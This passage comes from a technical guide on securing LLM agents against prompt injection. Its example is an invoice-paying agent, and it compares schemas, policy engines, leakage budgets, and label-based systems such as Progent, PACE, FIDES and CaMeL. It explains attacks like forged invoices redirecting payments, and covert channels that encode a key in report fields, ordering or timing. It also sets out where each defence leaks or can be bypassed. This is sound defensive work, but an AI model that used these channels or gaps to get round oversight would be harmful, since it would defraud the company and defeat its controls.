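The simplest limit is a fixed list of recipients. In *Silent Egress*, a list of approved web domains blocked all 30 attempts to send data to the attacker's address. However, someone has to approve each new recipient, and the list doesn't stop an attacker who is already on it. For example, a supplier who plants an instruction can read the result in the supplier portal. Showing each supplier only its own reports would at least reduce how many it can see.

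The company can then give the agent fewer values to choose from. The table lists several changes to the reporting tool, each added to the ones above it.

| Design of the report | Possible reports | Bits per report | Minimum reports for 128 bits | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,456 | 10.5 | 13 | None |
| Days until payment in four bands | 64 | 6 | 22 | Suppliers can't plan for an exact date |
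| Code sets the Boolean from bank records | 32 | 5 | 26 | The Boolean is wrong if the bank's data arrives late |
| Four statuses instead of eight | 16 | 4 | 32 | Suppliers have to ask why an invoice is on hold |
| Code fills in every field | 1 | 0 | The values can't carry it | Someone has to write rules for unusual cases |

The last design is a modern form of Lampson's masking. It doesn't completely remove the agent's influence, because the agent can still change a payment's status by delaying the payment.

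Rounding works for estimates and reports but not for payments, because the company can't settle an invoice for 2,480 by sending 2,500. Instead, code should take the payment amount from an invoice it has already checked against the order, so that the agent doesn't choose the amount.

A limit on the number of calls has to be well below the minimum in the table. With the original report, a limit of 12 calls would keep the whole key from leaving, but 12 reports can carry 126 bits of it, which would leave the attacker about four keys to try. A limit of six would leave about 65 bits unknown, but the agent couldn't report on a seventh invoice.

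A leakage budget is more flexible because it counts bits instead of calls. Metere's design gives each destination an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. Each suspicious message uses up some of it, and when it runs out, the system delays or blocks further suspicious messages. For free text, a scanner has to estimate how many bits to deduct. For example, a Base64 string of n characters can carry at most 6n bits. For typed fields, the company can calculate the number directly from the schema.

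With a budget of 64 bits per session, the agent could post six of the original reports. But an attacker could continue in the next session, so the company also needs to total the bits sent to each recipient over a longer period. Lan and colleagues similarly recommend comparing requests with each other and limiting how many an agent can make per session.

Honest reports use up the budget as quickly as dishonest ones. If the company handles 200 invoices a month and counts each report at full capacity, it needs a budget of about 2,100 bits, which is enough to leak sixteen keys. A budget small enough to protect one key would block most of the reports. Budgets therefore make more sense for occasional messages, such as answers to suppliers' questions, while code can fill in the routine reports.

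### Order and timing

Even if code sets every value, the agent may still choose when to post each report and in what order. There are 35! ways to order 35 reports, which is about 133 bits, so the order alone could reveal the whole key to someone who could see all of them. If a supplier can also tell in which minute of the day a report appeared, the choice of minute can carry up to 10.5 bits, as much as all the fields in the original report. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude the order of tool calls, timing and the length of network packets from their label-based system's guarantee.

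Random delays are an easy but partial defence. They slow a timing channel but don't close it, because the sender can repeat the message or spread it out until it gets through. Lampson made the same point about noisy channels in 1973. According to Metere, only a fixed schedule closes a timing channel completely.

The company could post all its reports at six every evening, sorted by invoice number, with one for every open invoice even if nothing has changed. The agent would then have no control over their order or timing. But suppliers would wait up to a day for news, and the portal would fill with reports that repeat the previous day's status.

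Metere points out that an agent that can decide whether to act can always convey at least one bit. In this case, the agent could leave an invoice unpaid until the next day, and the supplier would notice. The company can reduce this freedom by having code pay every approved invoice on its due date. The agent would then decide only which invoices to hold for a person to review, and that person would probably notice if the agent held too many.

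## Checking fields with schemas and policies

To compare an invoice's account number with the stored one, or limit a report to a fixed list of statuses, the company needs code that checks individual fields. A parser checks whether a record or tool call is well formed, for example whether every bracket closes. A validator checks whether each value has the right type and is in the allowed set. A policy determines whether the agent may make this call for this task. A payment of 2,480 to a thief's account can be well formed and match its schema, so stopping it requires a policy.

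### A tighter schema

The invoice schema shown earlier accepts an amount of any size, a note of any length and any number of extra fields. JSON Schema has keywords that close these gaps. The version below assumes that the company removes the attachment and handles it separately:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": { "enum": ["northfield_paper", "harbour_freight", "ilex_cleaning"] },
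    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000000 },
    "bank_account": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$"
    },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "amount_cents", "bank_account"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The integer type keeps sentences out of the amount, and the maximum catches some misplaced decimal points. The enum prevents a supplier from writing its own text. The length limit on the note is much weaker because 200 characters are enough for an instruction to the agent.

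The pattern requires two capital letters, two digits and between 11 and 30 further letters or digits, which is the general format of an international account number. The symbols ^ and $ require the match to start at the beginning of the string and finish at the end. Without them, JSON Schema accepts any string that contains a match, so a supplier could put a paragraph around a valid number. The pattern doesn't verify the check digits, but a few lines of code can.

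The last line rejects undeclared fields, so a supplier can no longer hide text in an invented field name. A developer has to repeat the setting in every nested record because it applies only to the level where it appears. The setting can also reject legitimate invoices if a supplier's software adds a harmless reference number, so the company may prefer to delete undeclared fields before the planner reads the record.

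### Constrained decoding

A schema can also control what a model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a record that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

p′(t) = p(t) ÷ (total probability of the permitted tokens)

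When the model reaches the value of the amount field, for instance, it can write a digit but not the word "two".

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of the answer but can make its content worse. Suppose an invoice comes from a company that isn't on the supplier list. Without the constraint, the model might give a probability of 90% to "unknown" and 6%, 3% and 1% to the three listed suppliers (treating each name as one token). Constrained decoding removes "unknown" and raises the others to 60%, 30% and 10%. The model then has to name a supplier that didn't send the invoice, and the record passes validation. Adding a value such as "not_listed" to the enum lets the model answer correctly, and code can send those invoices to a person.

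Constrained decoding does not check whether a payment is authorised, and a thief's account number fits the same pattern as Northfield's. The application should also validate the finished record, because many implementations support only part of JSON Schema and a model that reaches its output limit can stop before the record is complete.

### A policy for the invoice agent

A short policy for the invoice agent could look like this, leaving out the rules for reading invoices and purchase records:

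```
refuse every call unless a rule allows it

allow pay(supplier, amount_cents, bank_account) if
    supplier is in supplier_database
    and bank_account = supplier_database[supplier].bank_account
    and amount_cents is between 1 and 500000

allow post_report(status, days_until_payment, money_sent) if
    status is one of the listed statuses
    and days_until_payment is a whole number from 0 to 90
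    and money_sent is true or false

refuse any call that sends free text to an outside recipient,
    even if another rule allows it
```

Suppose the agent processes Northfield's invoice and proposes this call:

```
pay("northfield_paper", 248000, "GB82WEST12345698765432")
```

The policy allows the call because Northfield is in the database, the account number equals the stored one, and 248,000 cents is under the limit. The supplier name and account number are strings, but neither is free text because both have to equal stored values.

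Now suppose a forged invoice leads the agent to propose a different account:

```
pay("northfield_paper", 248000, "DE89370400440532013000")
```

This number fits the pattern and has correct check digits, but the policy blocks the call because it isn't Northfield's stored account number. An explanation in the invoice for a change of bank doesn't affect the result, however convincing it is.

The rule about free text has no effect yet, because the report contains none. It would apply if someone gave the agent an email tool or added a comment field to the report.

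Because the policy checks each call separately, a second payment of the same invoice would satisfy every condition, as would ten payments of 4,900 each.

### Progent

The invoice agent does one job, so a fixed policy suits it. A general assistant may summarise emails in the morning and send them in the afternoon, and a single policy that allowed both tasks would stop few attacks. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a separate policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

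A Progent rule has the form

effect tool when {conditions}, fallback

A rule's effect is "allow" or "forbid". Its conditions compare the call's arguments with fixed values, lists, lengths or regular expressions, and a rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Progent applies the forbid rules before the allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or return a message so the agent can try something else. Rules cannot look up records, so a rule for Northfield would have to contain the stored account number.

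The policy can change during a task:

1. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside data.
2. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It receives the call but not the result, so an injection in the result can't affect this decision.
3. If an update might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
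4. An SMT solver, a program that can test whether a logical statement always holds, compares the two policies.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval only if it would allow something that the old policy blocked. The approval can come from a person or from a rule that the developer has set. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

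The solver offers little protection against a forged invoice unless the invoice agent's initial policy restricts the account. If the policy permits only Northfield's stored account, the forged invoice can't add another without approval. But if the user only asked the agent to pay the bill, the initial policy might permit any account. The forged invoice could then lead the model to narrow the policy to the thief's account, and the solver would accept the change because the new policy allows fewer calls. The agent was already allowed to pay the thief, but now it can't pay the correct account.

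On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and maintained utility. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion in these runs to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check did not affect the results. The improvement came from the rules. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

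The rate on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the workload was modest. However, the researchers assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. An accounts clerk checking a supplier's new bank account can't always tell whether it is fraudulent.

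On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules stopped all of these attacks, but the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust.

The tests also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. This limit matters for false values. Choi and colleagues found that 22.2% of their data attacks succeeded against Progent, and they conclude that such checks can stop these attacks only with a fine-grained policy.

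*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that hand-written policies are prone to error and that an injection in a tool result may cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second problem if someone refuses the bad expansions.

### PACE: permissions that depend on where values came from

A Progent rule can check which account a payment goes to, but not where the agent got the account number. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines permissions with a record of each argument's origin. Ordinary code turns the user's request into a permission with limits on resources, arguments, purpose, budget and time. Text from the model can't widen that permission. Just before a tool call runs, the code matches each argument with the values already in use and records whether they came from the user, a tool, a web page or the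 agent's memory.

PACE then makes two checks. The effect check works out what the call would do and compares that with the permission. The path check builds a graph of the routes by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful action, and finds the lowest-weight set of links to cut. Cutting a link usually means blocking the call, but can mean rewriting an argument.

Suppose an employee tells the agent to pay Northfield up to 3,000. A payment of 2,480 is within that permission, so it can pass the effect check. But the amount came from the untrusted invoice, which creates a path from untrusted data to a payment. A strict path check would therefore block nearly every legitimate invoice.

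Li and colleagues found the same problem when they tested the parts of PACE separately on 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The table shows two of the benchmarks.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
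| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

On AgentDyn, the path check proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. Full PACE recovers some utility by allowing calls that the path check blocks but the effect check approves. This is a sensible compromise, but the formal guarantee applies only to a stricter version, which Li and colleagues did not test.

Across eight full benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. For the most successful type of attack on AgentDojo, it reduced the rate from 48.0% to zero with Qwen, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 100% to 8.1% with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Utility fell by less than three percentage points on every full benchmark, including AgentDyn, where it had halved on the smaller set of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the different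 mix of tasks, but its size makes it hard to predict how much utility a new agent would lose. PACE was less effective on one version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with gpt-5.6-luna.

In a smaller test, an attacker repeatedly revised injections to trigger 30 actions that the user hadn't permitted. The attacker succeeded on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE (95% interval 0% to 11.4%). The test didn't cover false account numbers in payments that the user did request.

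Progent did much worse in the same study than in its own paper. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, 8.8% to 46.4% of attacks succeeded against Progent, depending on the model, and at most 2.7% against PACE. One likely reason is that Progent's model reads the tool descriptions when it writes the initial policy and treats them as trustworthy. The company should therefore review the tool descriptions before letting a model write its policies.

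### Stating the expected format before reading

Progent and PACE check what the agent is about to do. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to incoming data. Before a tool runs, the agent's model specifies the expected data, its format and the limits on its values. The model then extracts only that data from the result, and the planner never receives the rest. For example, if the agent needs an invoice's due date, the planner receives the date but not an instruction in the invoice's note.

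This doesn't work when the agent needs the text itself, as in a request to summarise an email. For that case, Yu and colleagues give the text to the model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they treat the text as suspicious and ask the model to remove the part that caused the call. The table shows results on AgentDojo with both steps in use. Attack success rates are for the strongest of three attacks, and utility is measured without an attack.

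| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Utility, no defence | Utility, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The loss of utility is severe, and for Qwen the free-text step causes much of it. Qwen completed 63.9% of tasks with extraction alone, but only 42.3% with the free-text step alone. The model often deleted ordinary information that it mistook for an attempt to trigger a tool. An invoice agent could have even more trouble, because a legitimate invoice is a good reason to call the payment tool.

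Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a false value in the right format gets through the defence. If the agent looks up a doctor's payment address and receives the attacker's instead, the defence passes it on, because it is a valid address and the agent needs no unusual tool to use it.

Another weakness in the design is that a language model applies the format rules. The attacker's text reaches that model and might influence what it extracts. It would be safer for the model to write its expectations as a JSON Schema before the tool runs and for a validator to check the extracted data against it. A stricter approach lets only narrow types reach the planner.

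### Policy engines that companies can use now

Several vendors now sell or give away software that checks tool calls against rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one such service in March. The service runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and its rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. As in Progent, the service refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

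Cedar rules for the gateway can use the caller's identity and the arguments of the call. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, they can't refer to other kinds of records, so the invoice agent's policy wouldn't translate directly. The company could write one rule per supplier, with the stored account number in it, though AWS's *Limitations* lists a maximum of 1,000 policies per engine. It could instead compare the accounts in the payment tool. Cedar also has no regular expressions, so the pattern for account numbers has to stay in the tool's own schema.

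Ordinary Cedar rules have the same gap as the pseudocode because they check one call at a time. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, adds rules that depend on earlier calls. AWS released it as open source in August 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and quantity within the past hour. Similarly, the invoice company could permit a payment only if a recent lookup in the supplier database returned the same account number. A Dogwood rule can also count calls or add up amounts, which would stop the ten payments of 4,900.

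These rules can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. They would miss a duplicate invoice that arrives a week later, so the payment system still needs its own list of paid invoices. The caller also chooses the session's identifier, and a new session resets every count to zero. Ordinary code should therefore set the identifier, not the model. A count of payments includes the one the agent is requesting, so a rule that refuses payment once the count reaches one would block the first payment.

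Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview in April 2026, also checks each call before it runs and accepts rules written in several languages, including Cedar. In Microsoft's test, agents whose only safeguard was safety instructions in their prompts broke the rules in about 27% of adversarial cases, which is a good argument for enforcing rules outside the model. As of April 2026, the toolkit could not yet detect a harmful sequence of calls if each call was permitted on its own.

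A newer part of the toolkit, the Agent Control Specification, defines eight points at which a policy can run, including before and after each tool call. Microsoft's example is a policy that forbids an email agent from writing to outside recipients. At each point, the application passes the policy a snapshot that may include earlier calls, approvals and the sensitivity of data the agent has read. This is more flexible than AWS's fixed set of inputs. However, a rule about the supplier's stored account works only if the developer includes that account in the snapshot and takes it from the database instead of the invoice.

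### Writing the rules

A correct rule is more dependable than a text filter against a persistent attacker, because it blocks the hundredth payment to an unlisted account just as it blocked the first. But if the rule contains a mistake, an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly until someone notices.

Mistakes in policies are easy to make. One example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to permit refunds of "$500 or less" but permits only refunds of less than $500.

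AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in English and have a model translate it into Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how automated reasoning then checks the draft for logical faults. It can find a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. It can also find a rule that permits everything, or two rules where one cancels the other.

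The same analysis compares an edited policy with the old version. In AWS's example, a policy blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor limits the block to orders above 200 units. The added condition loosens the policy, though it looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old policy refused. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive, but it can't determine whether the company wanted that. It wouldn't catch the $500 mistake either, because that rule is logically sound. Someone has to compare the rule with what the company intended and test values at the limit.

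Writing the rules by hand is the better choice for the invoice agent because it has only two tools that affect the outside world, and the conditions for a payment rarely change. Most of the ongoing work is keeping the supplier database accurate and dealing with refused payments. AWS's temporal and standard rules can both run in a mode that only logs decisions, so the company can see which legitimate payments a rule would block before enforcing it.

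Writing rules by hand for every possible request to a general assistant would be impractical, but Progent's results suggest that a model can write useful ones. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with every model they tried as the policy writer. That is still too many successful attacks if payments have no other protection.

Progent can combine fixed rules from the company, which take priority, with rules that a model writes for each task. The company has to express its limits as forbid rules, because Progent doesn't check the task's rules once a fixed rule has allowed a call. For example, "Allow payments to stored accounts" would permit a payment to one of those accounts even when the user had only asked for a summary of the month's invoices. If the company instead writes "Forbid payments to any account except the stored ones", the task's rules can still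 block that payment.

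## Tracking where data came from with labels

A rule that permits only stored bank accounts works because the company already has a list of valid accounts. It has no such list for delivery dates, descriptions of goods or replies to suppliers' questions. A policy can still restrict these values based on where each one came from and who may read it. The value alone doesn't show either, so the software has to attach a label when the data arrives and copy that label to everything it computes from the data.

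### Denning's lattice and the join rule

Most access controls of the 1970s limited which files a program could open, but not where the contents could go afterwards. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed assigning every piece of data to a security class and checking each flow between classes. In this model, information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, so calculations count as flows as well as copies.

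The classes form a lattice, so any two classes have a join, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A result computed from medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Denning also showed that a sequence of steps is secure if each step is secure, so a program can check each step as it happens.

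Systems for agents usually track two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list the people who may read the data. The join, written ⊔, gives the label of anything computed from two inputs. For integrity, one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

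For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people who appear on both lists. Suppose A, B and C may read a purchase order, and B, C and D may read a bank statement. If an agent summarises the two documents together, the readers of the summary are

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A can't read the summary because it might reveal something from the bank statement, and D can't because it might reveal something from the order. In Microsoft's example of the early sales figures, Alex and Priya are allowed to read one email, and Alex and Marco the other. Only Alex is allowed to read a reply based on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

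### Taint modes in programming languages

Some programming languages have a simpler version of this, called taint checking, which tracks only whether data is trusted. Perl's taint mode marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input as tainted. One tainted value usually taints the whole expression that contains it. If a program uses tainted data in a command that starts a shell or changes a file, Perl stops the program with an error.

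Two of the exceptions would cause trouble for an invoice agent. The keys of a hash, Perl's equivalent of field names, are never tainted, so a supplier's text would lose its mark if a program used it as a field name. A program can also remove the mark by matching the data against a pattern and keeping the part that matches. The Perl manual warns that a careless pattern lets everything through, but even a careful one, such as the pattern for account numbers in the previous section, would remove the mark from a thief's account number.

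### How FIDES works

Labels are harder to track through a language model than through ordinary code. An interpreter can record which variables went into a sum, but a model reads the whole conversation at once, and its developers can't reliably tell which parts affected the answer. FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, therefore treats every part as having affected the answer and gives each response the join of the labels on everything the model read.

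This is safe but very restrictive. Once the agent had read one untrusted invoice, every later decision would be untrusted, and it could pay nobody. Most of FIDES's design is about keeping such data out of the planner's conversation, or context, in the first place:

1. A wrapper around each tool attaches labels to the JSON result. A label on one node covers everything below it, so a developer can label the whole record or each field separately.
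2. FIDES compares each node's label with the label of the context. If the node's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the value in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner chooses the next tool call and can use variable names as arguments.
4. If the planner needs a fact from a hidden value, it can send a question to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the context and all the data the model read.
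5. The planner can also open a variable and read it, but the context then takes on that variable's label.
6. Before a call runs, FIDES replaces the variable names with the stored values and their labels. A policy engine, which is ordinary code, then allows or refuses the call.

The rule for the quarantined model's answers matters because those answers often look harmless. Girrens and Wang use the same rule in SPA and explain that it prevents the model from "laundering" an attacker's content. Under this rule, a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted. FIDES can make limited exceptions for answers that carry very little information, such as a yes or no.

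Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The policy on consequential actions permits a call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted:

label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = T

The policy on permitted readers covers calls that send data somewhere. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set who can read the destination, the call may run only when

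R ⊆ S

The readers policy doesn't prevent an injection from determining which action the agent takes, but it limits what the action can reveal. The policy on actions, used alone, lets private data leave if the decision to send it was trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. A company can require both policies for its most sensitive tools.

### The invoice in FIDES

Suppose suppliers upload invoices through a portal with a login, so the company's invoice tool can fill in the supplier field itself. The supplier controls the other fields. In this example, as in Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES hides values only when they are untrusted, not when they are merely private.

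| Value | Type | Where it came from | Integrity | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Enum | Portal login | Trusted | The value |
| Invoice amount | Integer | Supplier | Untrusted | A variable name |
| Account on the invoice | String | Supplier | Untrusted | A variable name |
| Note | String | Supplier | Untrusted | A variable name |
| Attachment | Encoded file | Supplier | Untrusted | A variable name |
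| Stored account | String | Supplier database | Trusted | The value |
| Ordered amount | Integer | Purchase records | Trusted | The value |

The planner might first propose to pay exactly what the invoice asks for:

```
pay("northfield_paper", #invoice.amount_cents#, #invoice.bank_account#)
```

The decision to pay is trusted, because the planner has read only the user's request and trusted values. But the amount and the account are untrusted, so the policy on actions blocks the call. The engine compares labels without examining the content, so it treats an integer, which can't contain an instruction, the same way as a note full of instructions, and it doesn't have to decode the PDF. Any total the quarantined model extracts from the PDF is also untrusted.

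The policy also blocks the call when the invoice is genuine, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The policy would allow the planner to pay the ordered amount to the stored account instead, since both values are trusted. However, the company still needs to know that the invoice matches the order.

Ordinary code can make that comparison and return the ordered amount and stored account only if they match the invoice. Under the join rule, the result is still untrusted, since the invoice affected whether the code returned anything. The company has to relabel it as trusted, which is an endorsement. This endorsement seems reasonable because a forged invoice could influence whether the company pays one of Northfield's open orders, but not the amount or the receiving account. The company would use the same comparison without labels, but the labels prevent the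 planner from skipping it and paying straight from the invoice.

The readers policy would block the reporting tool from posting an invoice's status to Northfield's page, because the status depends partly on purchase records that only the company may read. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a more permissive rule for tools that send messages. A call could run if it satisfied the readers policy or if the planner had decided on it in a trusted context.

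That rule would let the report through, but when the context is trusted, it ignores the labels on the arguments. If the quarantined model worked out the number of days until payment from the note and the purchase records, the report could still contain part of a secret. It would be safer for code to calculate the status and for the company to declassify only that result.

### FIDES's results in 2025

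Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. They compared it with a basic planner, a planner that hides untrusted data but can never inspect it, and Tool Filter, in which a model removes unnecessary tools before the task starts. The table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases the researchers thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

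| Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Tool Filter | 20 | Not tested |
| Hidden variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

With the policy checks off, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open an untrusted variable and follow the instructions inside. In that setting, FIDES was no better than the much simpler Tool Filter. Hiding data makes an attack less likely to work, but the guarantee comes from the policy checks.

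The zeros exclude injections that only change the agent's text, such as one that makes it praise a particular destination, because FIDES doesn't try to stop those. More importantly for payments, the tests used a weaker version of the policy on actions, including for the tool that sends money. This version checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. The planner could use the quarantined model to get the account number from a forged bill, then pay that account without breaking the weaker policy. The full policy would block that payment, but the AgentDojo results don't measure how many ordinary tasks it would also block.

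Even the weaker policies reduced utility considerably. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model and planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, basic, checks off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
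| o1, basic, checks on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES, checks on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and about 16 points more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. In banking, it still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Many of those failures were by design, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

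A few tasks succeeded by luck. In one, the agent had to change the user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the planner judged a transaction suspicious only because the amount was large, and it happened to be right.

GPT-4o and o1 are old models now, and later work has also improved the planner. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that comparisons like the one above are a little unfair to FIDES. The protected agent has to work alone, while a real agent without labels would usually ask a person before each consequential action. When they counted these approvals with the model o3-mini, a basic agent needed about 48 across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19 with a similar completion rate.

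The paper's own agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but also gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid plans that would fail the check. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the basic agent.

Before reading a piece of data, Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would be risky for invoices, because a user who endorses an invoice also endorses its account number. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject any harmful call and didn't test whether they do.

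### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025, takes a different approach to planning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its privileged model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It finishes the program before any tool runs, so nothing in an invoice can add a step. For one invoice, the program might be:

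```python
invoice = read_invoice("0412")
total = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice, int)
supplier = get_supplier("northfield_paper")
pay("northfield_paper", total, supplier.bank_account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs these lines and calls the tools. On the second line, a quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an integer. The interpreter stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. The total's sources include the invoice, but the account comes only from the supplier database.

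Before the payment, a policy written as a Python function checks the call and these records, then allows or refuses the call. The company could require the account to come from the database but accept a total from the invoice if it doesn't exceed the order amount. FIDES can also set separate requirements for each argument.

Without the labels, separating the two models stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the program uses, according to the analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

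The interpreter has to set the labels, because an injection could mislead the model. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address stays untrusted. The paper proves that, in its formal language, changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that tests as trusted.

CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when the planning happens. FIDES chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one, and it can open a variable if it can't continue otherwise. A CaMeL program can contain branches and loops, but the model that wrote it never receives the results and can't change the plan. FIDES is therefore more flexible for a general assistant, whose next steps may depend on the contents of a document. The invoice agent follows the same few steps every time, so CaMeL suits it well, provided that unusual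 documents such as credit notes go to a person.

A fixed program also has practical advantages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that such a program has a fixed length, while FIDES's step-by-step planner isn't guaranteed to finish. The company can also check the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate each program into a model of all the paths it could take, then use a standard verification tool to test the model against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. Because the translation treats loops cautiously, the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

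The drawback is that CaMeL requires its own interpreter. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), programs for it can't define their own functions or use recursion. CaMeL's strict mode also covers implicit flows, but it completed only about a third of ordinary tasks in Choi and colleagues' tests.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports. A developer labels the data that each tool returns and specifies what data each sensitive tool accepts. For example, the payment tool could reject untrusted data, and the reporting tool could reject data that isn't public. If a call fails the check, the framework blocks it or asks a person, depending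 on the settings.

By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and has a quarantined model process them. Developers can turn this off, which makes the agent easier to debug. But the first invoice would then make the context untrusted for the rest of the run, and every payment in the batch would need approval. Processing each invoice in a separate run wouldn't help, because the agent would still have to read the invoice before paying it.

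Support outside the framework is also experimental. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's Model Context Protocol server and to make GitHub's command-line coding agent check them. The labels travel in a metadata field of the protocol's messages, so software that doesn't support labels can ignore them. For other servers, Microsoft offers a gateway that adds the labels. A developer has to give it the format of each tool's output, a policy, and a function that calculates the labels.

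### When the labels are wrong

All these systems depend on data being labeled correctly when it enters. If the invoice tool labels the supplier's account number as trusted, FIDES and CaMeL will treat it like the company's own records. If that number is wrong, a payment to it will still satisfy their guarantees.

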